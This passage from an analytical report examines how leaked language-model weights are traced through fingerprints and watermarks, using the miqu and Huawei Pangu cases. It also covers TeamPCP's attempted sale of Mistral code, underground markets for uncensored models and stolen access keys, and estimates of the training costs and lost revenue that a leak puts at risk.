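If a suspect model's weights are available, an investigator can compare them directly with the original's. Training starts from random values, which largely determine the function of each of the thousands of hidden units in a layer. The thousandth unit in one model therefore has no particular connection to the thousandth unit in a separately trained model. When a developer trains an existing model further, the units mostly still correspond to those in the same positions in the original.

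Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a statistical test:

1. Take the same layer from both models.
2. Pair each hidden unit in the first model with the most similar unit in the second, using each unit once.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the units' original order.
4. Calculate a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models had separate random starts.
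5. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models that share the LLaMA 7B architecture, with p-values too small for the computer to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁸). It clearly linked Llemma to Llama 2 even though Llemma had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2's own training used.

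The team also checked for false alarms by training two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starts. Across four stages of training and four versions of the test, the p-values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93. One of the sixteen fell below the usual threshold of 0.05, which is about what chance would produce, and it was still far above the values for models that were actually related.

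This exact test assumes that the two models have the same architecture and that nobody has deliberately disguised the weights. A second version drops both assumptions, but its p-values no longer have a mathematical guarantee. It still performed well on the 141 unrelated pairs, and it identified related models even after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. It can also trace parts of a model, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 models. An investigator would want this kind of result for a merged model.

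Other work supports the idea that a model's random starting values leave a lasting trace. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports a fingerprint that identified a model's lineage at every saved stage of training and survived further training on varied data. Models with different starting values had different fingerprints even when they were trained on the same data in the same order. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) gives a more cautious assessment of weight-based fingerprints in general. It finds that they usually survive mild further training, but that merging models tends to weaken them unless the fingerprinting method accounts for it. Checking them also requires access to the suspect model's weights, which an owner can seldom get if that model is closed.

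Zhu and colleagues also applied their test to miqu and found that its weights were related to those of Llama 2 70B, again with a p-value too small to represent. Two other models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, gave p-values of 0.571 and 0.539, as expected for unrelated models.

This confirms Arthur Mensch's statement that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2, but it does not connect miqu to Mistral, because anyone with enough processors could have made such a model from Llama 2's public weights. Comparing weights could have proved that Mistral made miqu only if Mistral had supplied its private original. The public attribution to Mistral therefore still depends on Mensch's confirmation, which is convincing mainly because he had little to gain from making it up.

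### Marks the owner plants

The watermark Mensch mentioned is a different kind of evidence, because the owner adds it on purpose, whereas a fingerprint arises from ordinary training.

The best-known type of watermark marks the text a model generates. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the software nudges the model towards green ones. Readers don't notice the difference, but the owner can use the key to count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above the expected number, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million passages.

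The Alpaca team marked the text from its online demonstration in this way, but acknowledged that the protection would no longer work once people had the weights. The software that runs a model usually adds this type of mark, and a leaked file doesn't include the owner's software. To trace a leak, the owner has to train the mark into the weights.

*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes one way to mark a model so that its owner can identify a stolen copy. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to produce a detectable statistical pattern only when it answers questions on a chosen subject, in this case mathematics. They could detect the pattern with 1,000 mathematics questions, but found no trace of it with 1,000 questions each on programming, medicine and general topics. The owner can check a suspect model through an ordinary paid account, while somebody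 who holds a stolen copy doesn't know which subject to examine.

Unlike a natural fingerprint, a planted mark can be different in each customer's copy, so the owner can tell whose copy leaked. Mistral may have done this, since Mensch knew within days that the source was a customer's employee. But he did not describe the watermark or say that it had led him to the customer, and Mistral could equally have relied on access records or a confession. Outsiders cannot test for the mark without knowing what to look for, so it gives them no evidence beyond Mensch's word.

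### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

Everyone agreed about miqu once Mistral had spoken. The argument over Pangu Pro MoE shows what happens when the accused developer says no.

Huawei released the model's weights on 30 June 2025. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Huawei was accused of reusing public weights and presenting the result as its own work, not of stealing a secret file.

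In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) use a much simpler fingerprint than Zhu and colleagues do. For each layer, they calculate the standard deviation of the weights in each of four matrices in the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. This produces four curves that run from the first layer to the last. To compare two models, they rescale the curves and measure how closely one model's curves correlate with the other's. A correlation of 1 means the shapes are identical.

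Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The paper also shows that the curves barely changed in several models with a known parent. One of these was a Qwen model that Alibaba had converted from an ordinary design to a mixture of experts, the same conversion Huawei supposedly carried out. A second piece of evidence is a line in Pangu's published code, "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (Zhang, 2025).

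Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that Huawei had developed and trained it independently on its own Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code, in line with the licences.

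That reply explains the copyright line fairly well. Code and weights are separate, and a developer who borrows Alibaba's code is supposed to keep its copyright notice. The line shows that Huawei used some Qwen code, which Huawei does not deny.

The correlation of 0.927 is harder to dismiss, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Each curve has only one point per layer, and two curves that both rise or both fall across the layers will correlate even if the models are unrelated. Yoon and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.9 between models in the Qwen family, so Pangu's score is close to the highest of the others. A dozen models are also too few to establish how often the method gives a false alarm. Pangu also has a different tokenizer from Qwen, and the paper's explanation, that Huawei reset the affected weights, is a guess.

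The paper goes well beyond its measurements, speculating about Huawei's motives and accusing its staff of misconduct. According to Zhang, the author who posted it claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The Decoder found that the analysis had since disappeared from GitHub. All this weakens the accusers' case, but it doesn't make the numbers wrong, and other people can recalculate them because both models are public.

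This evidence makes it reasonable to suspect that Huawei's model descends from Qwen, but does not establish it. A test that matches individual hidden units, like the second one from Zhu and colleagues, would be far more informative than four curves. Huawei could also show an independent examiner the weights it saved in the first days of training, which should not resemble Qwen's if the model really started from random numbers.

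## What underground sellers offer

Every leaked language model described so far spread for free, and a preliminary search found no confirmed sale of a laboratory's secret weights. The search was not a systematic survey of underground markets and could easily have missed a discreet sale. Sellers do advertise stolen source code, access to other people's AI accounts, and free models under new names.

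### The Mistral repositories

In May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP asked $25,000 for a collection of files from Mistral. The group had appeared in late 2025 and specialised in using each attack to gain access for the next, as Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) explains. It hid malicious code in a free tool that many programmers use, collected the passwords and keys of developers who installed it, and used them to tamper with other tools. A self-copying program, Mini Shai-Hulud, automated part of the work.

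The program reached Mistral through TanStack, a set of free components for building websites. According to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), the attackers published doctored versions of the software that customers use to connect their programs to Mistral's models. Each doctored version stayed online for roughly three hours on the night of 11 to 12 May. The Python version collected credentials from the computers that ran it, but the JavaScript versions didn't work because they called a file that didn't exist. Mistral found that the attack had involved a developer's device, reported "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure", and closed its investigation on 14 May.

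The news site BleepingComputer reported the same day that TeamPCP was threatening to leak Mistral's source code unless somebody bought it. The security company GajShield reposted a summary under the original headline, *TeamPCP hackers advertise Mistral AI code repos for sale*. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that TeamPCP offered about 450 repositories (a repository holds a software project's files and their history), around 5 GB in total, at a negotiable price. The group would sell to only one buyer, and Mistral could bid. If nobody bought the files within a week, the group would release them all for free.

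TechRadar reports that the sale was on the dark web. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* describes a post on a hacking forum, which may have been accessible with an ordinary web browser.

Hackread found no public evidence that the files were genuine. The post contained no samples, and the seller told buyers to confirm the group's identity from its earlier attacks. The post listed 24 archive names. Several suggested internal tools for fine-tuning or running models, and one mentioned Pfizer. The names look plausible for an AI company, but anyone who knew Mistral's products could have invented most of them.

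Mistral then confirmed part of the story, telling BleepingComputer that the attackers had compromised a codebase management system, which developers use to store and track code. It added that the affected data was not part of its core repositories and that the attackers had not reached its hosted services, user data, or research and testing environments. The attackers therefore probably took some code, but the number of repositories and the description of their contents are still based only on the seller's claims.

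Mistral's public advisory covers only the doctored software, not any stolen repositories. On 11 September, Mistral AI's *Security advisories* listed only one other entry, from March, about how its AI Studio product handled files. Mistral reserves these notices for events that can require customers to act, which may explain the omission. Anyone who relied on the advisories would not have learned that the company's code was for sale.

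### Could 5 GB contain a model?

The size of the archive allows a rough check on whether TeamPCP was selling weights. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a model with 128 billion parameters needs:

128 billion × 0.5 bytes = 64 GB

That is almost thirteen times the size of the whole archive. Compression would not account for the difference, because it shrinks trained weights far less than it shrinks source code.

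The seller advertised source code, and none of the 24 archive names refers to weights. The 5 GB averages about 11 MB for each of the 450 repositories, an ordinary size for a software project. A small model could still have fitted, since 5 GB holds about 10 billion parameters at 4 bits each, more than Mistral 7B has. The archive could also have held LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons that modify an existing model. An adapter made for a customer might be valuable to someone who already had the published model.

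The listing is therefore good evidence that criminals will try to sell an AI laboratory's code, but no evidence that they had one of its large models.

### After the deadline

No reports turned up of a sale in the weeks after the deadline, or of the free release that TeamPCP had threatened. On 26 August, police in Western Australia arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of being core members of the group.

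Three weeks later, on 17 September, someone posted an advertisement titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" on a cybercrime forum. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*, reported the next day that Mistral denied any intrusion. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, noted that the code closely resembled the material from May.

Mistral's denial and the advertisement could both be truthful if the seller was offering files stolen four months earlier, which would not have required a new break-in. In that case, the promise to sell to a single buyer had not kept the files off the market. TeamPCP may never have found a buyer, or may have found one who was now reselling them. Another criminal group may have had a copy all along. The seller could also have been a fraudster reusing the names from the May post, all of which Hackread had published.

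### How much stolen code earns

TeamPCP also tried to sell GitHub's own source code. The Hacker News (2026) reported an asking price of at least $50,000 for about 4,000 repositories. That minimum works out to about $12.50 per repository, compared with about $56 for Mistral's. The group may have thought an AI company's code was worth more, but two asking prices are weak evidence of that, and neither shows what anyone paid.

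In the machine-translated *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*, a TeamPCP member who called himself T discusses the GitHub sale with the interviewer, Erez Yalon, and says the group is "here for money, and as quickly as possible". The group said its highest offer so far was $95,000. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate bids, and the transcript contains no claim that anyone had paid.

Mon Guide Finance cites Austin Larsen, a researcher at Google, as saying that TeamPCP had made only a few tens of thousands of dollars from its stolen credentials. Google was in a good position to know, because an analyst from its subsidiary Mandiant had infiltrated the group in March and could see the server where it kept the credentials. Larsen's figure covers only the credentials, so it does not show what happened to the GitHub code.

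To earn more, TeamPCP gave other criminals access to its data in return for a share of any ransom. One partner, ShinyHunters, began extorting victims on its own, kept the commission, and then publicly broke with the group. Sellers of stolen information commonly face this problem because they have no practical way to enforce an agreement once the other side has a copy.

Companies had already spent several hundred million dollars on repairs, according to Mon Guide Finance, thousands of times what Larsen says the thieves earned from the credentials. An underground price is therefore a poor measure of how much a theft costs its victims, and $25,000 is not a reliable estimate of what Mistral's research is worth.

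### How much of the underground market involves AI

Two studies found few underground listings about malicious AI services or uncensored models. In *Malla* (2024), Zilong Lin and colleagues found 25 listings for 14 malicious AI services among 13,353 underground listings. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models among 16,106 on three forums. They use "uncensored" to mean without proper safeguards against harmful requests.

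| Study | AI-related listings | All listings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Malla* (2024) | 25 | 13,353 | 0.19% |
| Lin and colleagues (2025) | 32 | 16,106 | 0.20% |

In both studies, about one listing in 500 was relevant, which suggests that AI products were a very small part of what these markets advertised. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers counted different things, and they don't show whether the trade was growing. They also predate the models of 2026. The researchers weren't looking for stolen weights in either study, so the results can't rule out that somebody was selling them.

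According to the 32 listings, forum members mostly wanted uncensored models for erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking. Experienced users also taught newcomers to build their own alternatives to WormGPT and FraudGPT, two paid criminal chatbots, and shared scripts for doing it. This hurts sellers of criminal chatbots, because their customers can learn on the same forum to build their own.

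### Free models under new names

Sellers can build these products on uncensored models, which are free and plentiful. Lin and colleagues examined 17,104 models on Hugging Face and classified 11,598 of them, about two thirds, as uncensored. To do this, they mapped which models and training datasets had been used to make others. They started with a small set of known cases and trained software to infer the status of the rest from related models and datasets. Testing every model on the site would have been impractical because it hosted some 700,000 language models in June 2024, and installing them all, at ten minutes each, would take more than thirteen years.

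They then tested a random sample of 84 models they had classified as uncensored, and all 84 were uncensored. When a sample of *n* contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 3/*n*, or 3.6 per cent here, so the classification seems reliable.

The definition is broad, however. It includes Mistral 7B, which its developer released without content moderation and which alone accounts for more than 19 million downloads, presumably mostly by people who are not criminals. The total of 11,598 is best read as a count of available models that would not refuse a criminal's request, and it does not measure how many criminals make such requests.

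Some of these models descend from LLaMA. Of the examples Lin and colleagues name, one belongs to the WizardLM family, which began with the original LLaMA, another has Llama 2 in its name, and at least two others come from Mistral 7B. Meta and Mistral published Llama 2 and Mistral 7B themselves, so only the WizardLM example could be connected to the 2023 leak, and its developer may have had an authorised copy. The leak gave hobbyists an early start, but criminals have been able to get free models without it for years.

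Sellers turn these free files into products by adding a name, a chat window and a computer to run them on. *Malla* examined 212 malicious AI applications and identified only eight underlying language models, which means that many products that looked different ran on the same model. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University reported that sellers offered open models as "hacker AI" for $60 to $700.

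A buyer might still get something for that money, because running a model oneself takes suitable hardware and some skill. Someone who wants to write phishing emails right away may prefer to pay $60. The seller's deception is to suggest that they have built or stolen something special. An inexperienced buyer will struggle to tell, because almost any model without safeguards looks impressive to someone whose requests other models have always refused.

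Similar businesses operate openly on the ordinary web. Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI tools and found 52 web applications that used uncensored models. One, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. If only a fifth paid, the service would take in about $56,000 a month, in the same range as TeamPCP's total earnings from its stolen credentials. A subscription business built on free weights can evidently be worth more than a large collection of stolen secrets, with less risk of arrest.

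These sellers sometimes infringe the original developers' rights. By the researchers' count, at least a quarter of the open models behind the applications were used in ways that broke their licences. The sellers misused files that the developers had given away, so no leak was involved. Removing a file from one site would achieve little, since a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had already spread to five other hosting platforms.

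### Stolen access at a discount

Customers who want to use a strong closed model can buy stolen access to it. Google's analysts told the Financial Times in September 2026 that sellers were offering such access at up to 97 per cent off. Sellers can afford such discounts because the bill goes to the account's real owner.

The thefts that supply this market can be very large. In March 2026 TeamPCP tampered with LiteLLM, a free program that connects users to more than 100 language models. Such a program is an unusually good target because a company that uses it may keep keys for several AI services in one place. *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) cites an analysis by the security firm CloudSEK, which found that the attack collected cloud keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. Not all of these secrets would have given access to an AI service,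 and Krebs does not say how many did.

Stolen keys lose value quickly because the provider can cancel them. When Google's infiltrator found TeamPCP's collection, Google first warned the providers, including Amazon and Microsoft, so that they could revoke the credentials. T told Yalon that the group prioritised large organisations and credentials about to expire.

A steep discount makes up for this risk. Suppose that a buyer pays a fraction *c* of the normal price and expects to receive a fraction *q* of the promised use before the key stops working. The effective price, as a fraction of the normal one, is:

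*c* ÷ *q*

If a key sells for 3 per cent of the normal price of the use it promises (*c* = 0.03), a buyer who gets only a tenth of that use still pays just 30 per cent of the normal price for it. The buyer loses money only if the key fails before delivering 3 per cent of the promised use. This helps explain how the market can survive despite such unreliable goods. Buyers also risk receiving a key that never worked.

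Some people get access to restricted models outside any visible market. A group from a private online forum reportedly got into Claude Mythos (Davies, 2026). For someone who only wants answers from a model, such access is nearly as good as having the weights and requires no hardware.

### Why weights are rarely on offer

Free alternatives are probably the main reason ordinary criminals don't buy stolen weights. To them, a stolen model is worth only its advantage over the best model they can download for free, and for phishing emails or erotic role-play that advantage is small. It would matter more to skilled hackers, who might pay well for a model that finds software flaws better than any free one. Some of them already use AI. Google intercepted an attack program, made with the help of an AI tool, that could bypass two-factor authentication in a widely used login product. But these hackers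 can buy cheap stolen access keys instead, so free models and stolen keys cover most of the demand.

Running costs are a weaker explanation for why no known criminal business has been built on a stolen model. They can explain why few people would buy the file for their own use, since an individual working from home could not afford to run the largest models. But a criminal group could afford to rent the processors, and it could spread the cost over many customers by selling the model's answers.

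Buyers also have trouble checking what they are paying for. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed that buyers don't know what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. A seller of source code can partly avoid this problem by showing a few files, but a short extract from a file of weights is just a list of numbers. Letting the buyer chat with the model proves little, because the seller could be passing the questions to the developer's own paid service.

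TeamPCP's Mistral listing provided no samples and relied on the group's reputation. A group with a record of real intrusions could presumably advertise weights the same way, so the difficulty of inspecting them should reduce sales and prices more than it reduces advertising.

The possibility of resale lowers the price further. Suppose that exclusive possession of a model is worth *V* to a buyer, that a copy is worth *v* once other people have it too, and that the buyer thinks the seller will resell with probability *r*. The most the buyer should pay is:

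(1 − *r*)*V* + *rv*

If *v* is close to zero and *r* is 0.8, that is only a fifth of *V*. The figures are invented, but TeamPCP's dealings suggest that *r* should be high. Its own partner cheated it, and what appears to be the same Mistral code was on sale again four months after the group promised it to a single buyer.

But thieves advertise source code, which has the same weakness, so neither resale nor inspection can explain on its own why code appears on forums and weights do not. A simpler explanation is that few thieves have any weights to sell. Many developers keep code on their computers, in small files that they copy every day. The weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes, and most programmers have no reason to keep them on a laptop.

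TeamPCP's record fits this explanation. Australian police say the group compromised more than a thousand organisations. It breached Mistral and some OpenAI employees' computers, but the Mistral material it put up for sale was code. The customer weights that intruders reached at Fireworks AI were incomplete. If criminals regularly obtained complete models but struggled to sell them, one would expect to see some failed advertisements, as with the Mistral code.

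Fear of the police may also keep the most valuable files off public forums. An advertisement for a leading laboratory's weights would attract investigators immediately, and a Google analyst was in TeamPCP's internal chat. T told Yalon that it would soon be time to stop, given the balance of risk and reward.

### Sales that nobody would see

All of these explanations concern criminals who advertise openly. A government buyer, by contrast, could afford the hardware, employ experts to test the file, and pay for secrecy, and it would want exclusive use of the model more than a forum member would. A thief with the weights of a leading model would have good reason to approach a government privately, and neither side would gain from publicity.

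The lack of forum advertisements for weights is reasonable evidence that no busy criminal market in them exists, because a seller who wants many customers has to be visible to them. It is almost no evidence about whether a single private sale to a state has taken place, since such a sale would produce no listing for researchers to count.

Fingerprinting would help detect a sale only if the buyer released the model or let outsiders use it, and an intelligence service could keep it on its own computers indefinitely. A sale to such a buyer would more likely come to light through a defector, a criminal prosecution or another country's spies. A state might also prefer to steal the weights itself instead of buying them.

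## How much investment a leak puts at risk

TeamPCP's asking price of $25,000 for Mistral's code is far below what it costs to develop a leading model, while a laboratory's whole research budget is far too high an estimate of what one stolen file is worth. Four amounts are easy to confuse:

- the cost of the final training run, which produced this particular file
- the cost of all the research behind it, including failed experiments and salaries
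- the amount a rival saves by having the file
- the revenue the owner loses because someone else has the model

The owner of a leaked model has already paid for the training and research, and still has a working model. The leak makes the owner poorer only through lost revenue and the expense of dealing with the leak. The training and research costs matter mainly because they affect how much a rival saves.

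### Final training runs

Touvron and colleagues recorded 1,022,362 processor-hours for LLaMA 65B. At an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, the run would cost:

1,022,362 × $2 ≈ $2.04 million

That price is within the $1.50 to $3.00 range that *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes for a newer Nvidia processor. Renting A100s may have cost more in early 2023. The Alpaca team paid less than $100 for three hours on eight of them, or at most $4.17 per processor-hour. At that rate, training LLaMA would have cost no more than $4.3 million.

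Another group's experience suggests this is about right. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a different 65-billion-parameter model, which its developers trained from scratch on 480 A100s in about 100 days. That comes to 1.15 million processor-hours, or $2.3 million at $2 per hour.

Estimates for larger models depend heavily on the accounting method. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts GPT-4's final run at $40 million and Gemini Ultra's at $30 million, well below the $78 million and nearly $200 million that RAND cites. The lower estimates cover electricity and hardware depreciation during the run. The higher ones probably price the same work at cloud rental rates, which is closer to what a rival without its own data centre would pay.

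Costs have risen since then. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably cost more still. Epoch estimates that training it took about 940 septillion calculations (9.4 × 10²⁶), the highest figure in its database, according to Our World in Data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of text. By that rule, LLaMA 65B needed about 0.55 septillion, so GPT-6 Astra took roughly 1,700 times as many calculations to train.

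Denain and Wu convert calculations into dollars with this formula:

cost = calculations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per processor-hour

Peak speed is the most calculations a processor can do per second, which is 989 trillion for the one they use. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the processor achieves in practice, which they assume is 15 to 35 per cent for most training. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per processor-hour, GPT-6 Astra would take about 1.06 billion processor-hours and cost $2.1 billion. Across the full ranges of utilisation and hourly price, the cost runs from $1.1 billion to $5.3 billion.

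OpenAI probably paid less than the formula gives, because newer processors do more calculations per dollar. A reasonable guess for the cost of the largest runs of 2026 is therefore several hundred million to a few billion dollars. That could be too low for some models, since Epoch has no estimate for many of the newest ones.

### The research behind the final run

Developers use most of their research computing for small-scale experiments, generating training data and training models they never release, rather than for final training runs. Denain and Wu estimated how much went to final runs at three companies, two of which had just published their accounts to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

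| Company and period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

MiniMax's share is higher partly because it also makes video models. Without them, final runs account for about 12 per cent, a slight underestimate because the total still includes video research.

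Touvron and colleagues estimated that they used 2,048 processors for about five months to develop the four LLaMA models. Running continuously, the processors would have provided 7.5 million processor-hours, while the paper's electricity figure implies about 6 million. At $2 per processor-hour, the total would cost $12 million to $15 million. The final training runs of all four models took 1.77 million processor-hours, or 24 to 30 per cent of the total, and the 65B model alone took 14 to 17 per cent.

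Totals in company accounts are much larger because they include salaries and other costs. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, about $19 billion of it on research and development, according to Financial Times figures that Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training models that year.

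Spending on computing has continued to grow in 2026. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You (*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). These figures include the cost of answering customers' questions, so they overstate what Anthropic spends on developing models.

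One leaked file does not put all of this research at risk. The weights reflect the experiments that succeeded but do not record the ones that failed, and a thief cannot easily work out from the weights how to build the next model. OpenAI can still use what it learned in 2025 for every later model, even if one of those models leaks.

### What a rival saves

A rival that steals a model avoids the cost of building an equal one. That cost is usually less than the original developer spent, because the rival wouldn't have to repeat the failed experiments. Denain and Wu list several ways to learn from a leading company without its weights, including reading publications, hearing rumours, studying how its model behaves, and simply knowing that something is possible.

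If that is right, the replacement cost lies between the cost of the final run and the full cost of the research. For everything OpenAI released from its 2024 spending, that range is roughly $500 million to $5 billion, and the evidence does not narrow it much. One would expect companies that copy the leaders to use a larger share of their computing for final runs. MiniMax seems to, but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

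The rival may also have a cheaper option than training from scratch. Let *R* be the cost of building an equal model and *F* the cost of improving the best free model until it is equally good. The stolen file then saves:

the smaller of *R* and *F*

Free models can greatly reduce *F*. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million processor-hours, or $6.6 million at $2 per hour, and *Llama 2* (2023) points out that other companies were spared that expense because Meta released the models. Anyone who took miqu, which Mistral had built on Llama 2, therefore avoided only the cost of Mistral's retraining.

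A criminal group that could never have trained a model saves no money by stealing one, but it gains abilities it could not have built itself. The same applies to a government that has money but too few processors, for which a stolen model could be worth more than *R*.

### How quickly the saving shrinks

Training a model of a given ability becomes cheaper over time, as developers improve their methods and computing prices fall. Suppose that the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year. A file that cost *R* to replace at first then costs this much to replace after *t* years:

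*R* ÷ *g*ᵗ

If *R* is $500 million and *g* is 3, the replacement cost is $500 million ÷ √3, or $289 million, after six months and $167 million after a year. The value of 3 is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it:

| Assumed *g* | After six months | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $354 million | $250 million |
| 3 | $289 million | $167 million |
| 10 | $158 million | $50 million |

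The LLaMA paper provides one rough measurement of *g*. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model designed to match OpenAI's GPT-3, which took about 809,000 processor-hours to train. Nine months later, LLaMA 13B did better than GPT-3 on most tests after only 135,000 hours of training on the same type of processor. This sixfold fall in nine months is equivalent to a *g* of about 11. That figure is probably too high to be typical, because it comes from comparing an unusually efficient model with a rather inefficient one, but it shows that the table's last row is possible.

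By this formula, with a *g* of 3, the cost of repeating miqu's training would have fallen by about 30 per cent in the four months before it leaked.

The formula assumes a smooth decline, but the saving can also disappear suddenly when someone releases an equally good model for free. Once Meta released Llama 2, about four months after the LLaMA leak, a company that wanted a model of this kind had almost nothing to gain from the leaked file.

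Free models may take a little longer to catch up with leading closed models. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. Epoch AI had found in 2025 that open models small enough for a home graphics card were a year or less behind the leaders. A file worth $289 million to a rival six months after the model's release might therefore be worth very little after eight, at least for cyber work. A model stolen before its release would keep its advantage for longer, because free models would take longer to catch up.

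The rate at which the price of using models falls is the wrong value for *g*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the price per token at a fixed level of performance may fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 per year, depending on the level. It also cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold per year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

These figures describe what customers pay to use a model, which can fall much faster than the cost of training one. A developer may spend more to train a small model for longer so that it is cheaper to run. Sellers also cut prices to win customers. With 100 in the formula instead of 3, the $500 million file would be valued at $50 million after six months, less than a fifth of the earlier result.

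### What it costs to run a stolen model

Kimi K3 is a useful stand-in for a large closed model. Its 4-bit weights take up 1.4 TB, which could barely fit on 18 processors with 80 GB of memory each. Using 24 would leave some room for the text the model is processing.

At $2 per processor-hour, renting 24 processors costs $48 per hour, or about $420,000 for a year of continuous use. With Denain and Wu's price range, the annual cost is $315,000 to $630,000. A thief who needed the model for only 100 hours would pay $4,800. Buying the processors would cost about $720,000 at $30,000 each, plus servers and electricity. The $30,000 price is an assumption consistent with the "tens of thousands of dollars" in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Running the weights at 16 bits would take about four times as many processors.

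Many companies and universities could afford this, as could a well-organised criminal group. They could also find the hardware, because Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A hobbyist could rent enough processors for an afternoon but would struggle to keep the model running.

Governments would have even less trouble. According to Epoch, Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. This is a serious handicap for training, which may take a billion processor-hours, but not for running a few copies of a finished model. A state that is short of processors therefore has more reason to want stolen weights.

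Selling the model's answers to thousands of customers is far more expensive. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on computing to serve its customers in 2025, or 60 cents for each dollar of its $4.5 billion revenue. A thief with equally efficient computers would have to charge at least 60 per cent of Anthropic's price to avoid losing money, even with no training costs to recover.

Such a seller could not match the discounts on stolen access. Its version would probably appeal only to buyers who want to modify the model, avoid the developer's monitoring, or who worry that stolen access will stop working. A large company that already had data centres and customers, and could sell the model under its own name, would be a more serious competitor to the owner.

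### How much revenue the owner could lose

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Most of it came from customers who pay by the token (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). A business that pays this way can move some of its work elsewhere without cancelling anything.

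Suppose that a leak costs the owner a share *s* of its sales, that those sales are worth *M* per month, and that the effect lasts for *m* months, until a better model replaces the leaked one. The lost revenue is:

*s* × *M* × *m*

Losing 1 per cent of its sales for six months would cost Anthropic about $340 million. Losing 5 per cent would cost it $1.7 billion, close to the formula's estimate for GPT-6 Astra's whole training run. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody has measured *s* for a leaked language model.

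The effect on profit depends on whether the owner can cut its costs. Anthropic would need less computing if it had fewer questions to answer, and at its 2025 margins a $340 million fall in revenue would reduce profit by about $136 million. But Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has committed to paying for computing while its customers can leave at any time. If it could not cut its spending at all, profit would fall by the full $340 million. Spread over two quarters, that would be $170 million each, which is large compared with the company's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million.

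A leak could also reduce revenue without taking away any customers, by forcing the owner to lower its prices. Anthropic reported that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. No leak was involved, and Nolan suggests that competition may have been the reason. If so, ordinary competition can cost a laboratory hundreds of millions of dollars, and some of the revenue a leak appears to destroy would have been lost anyway.

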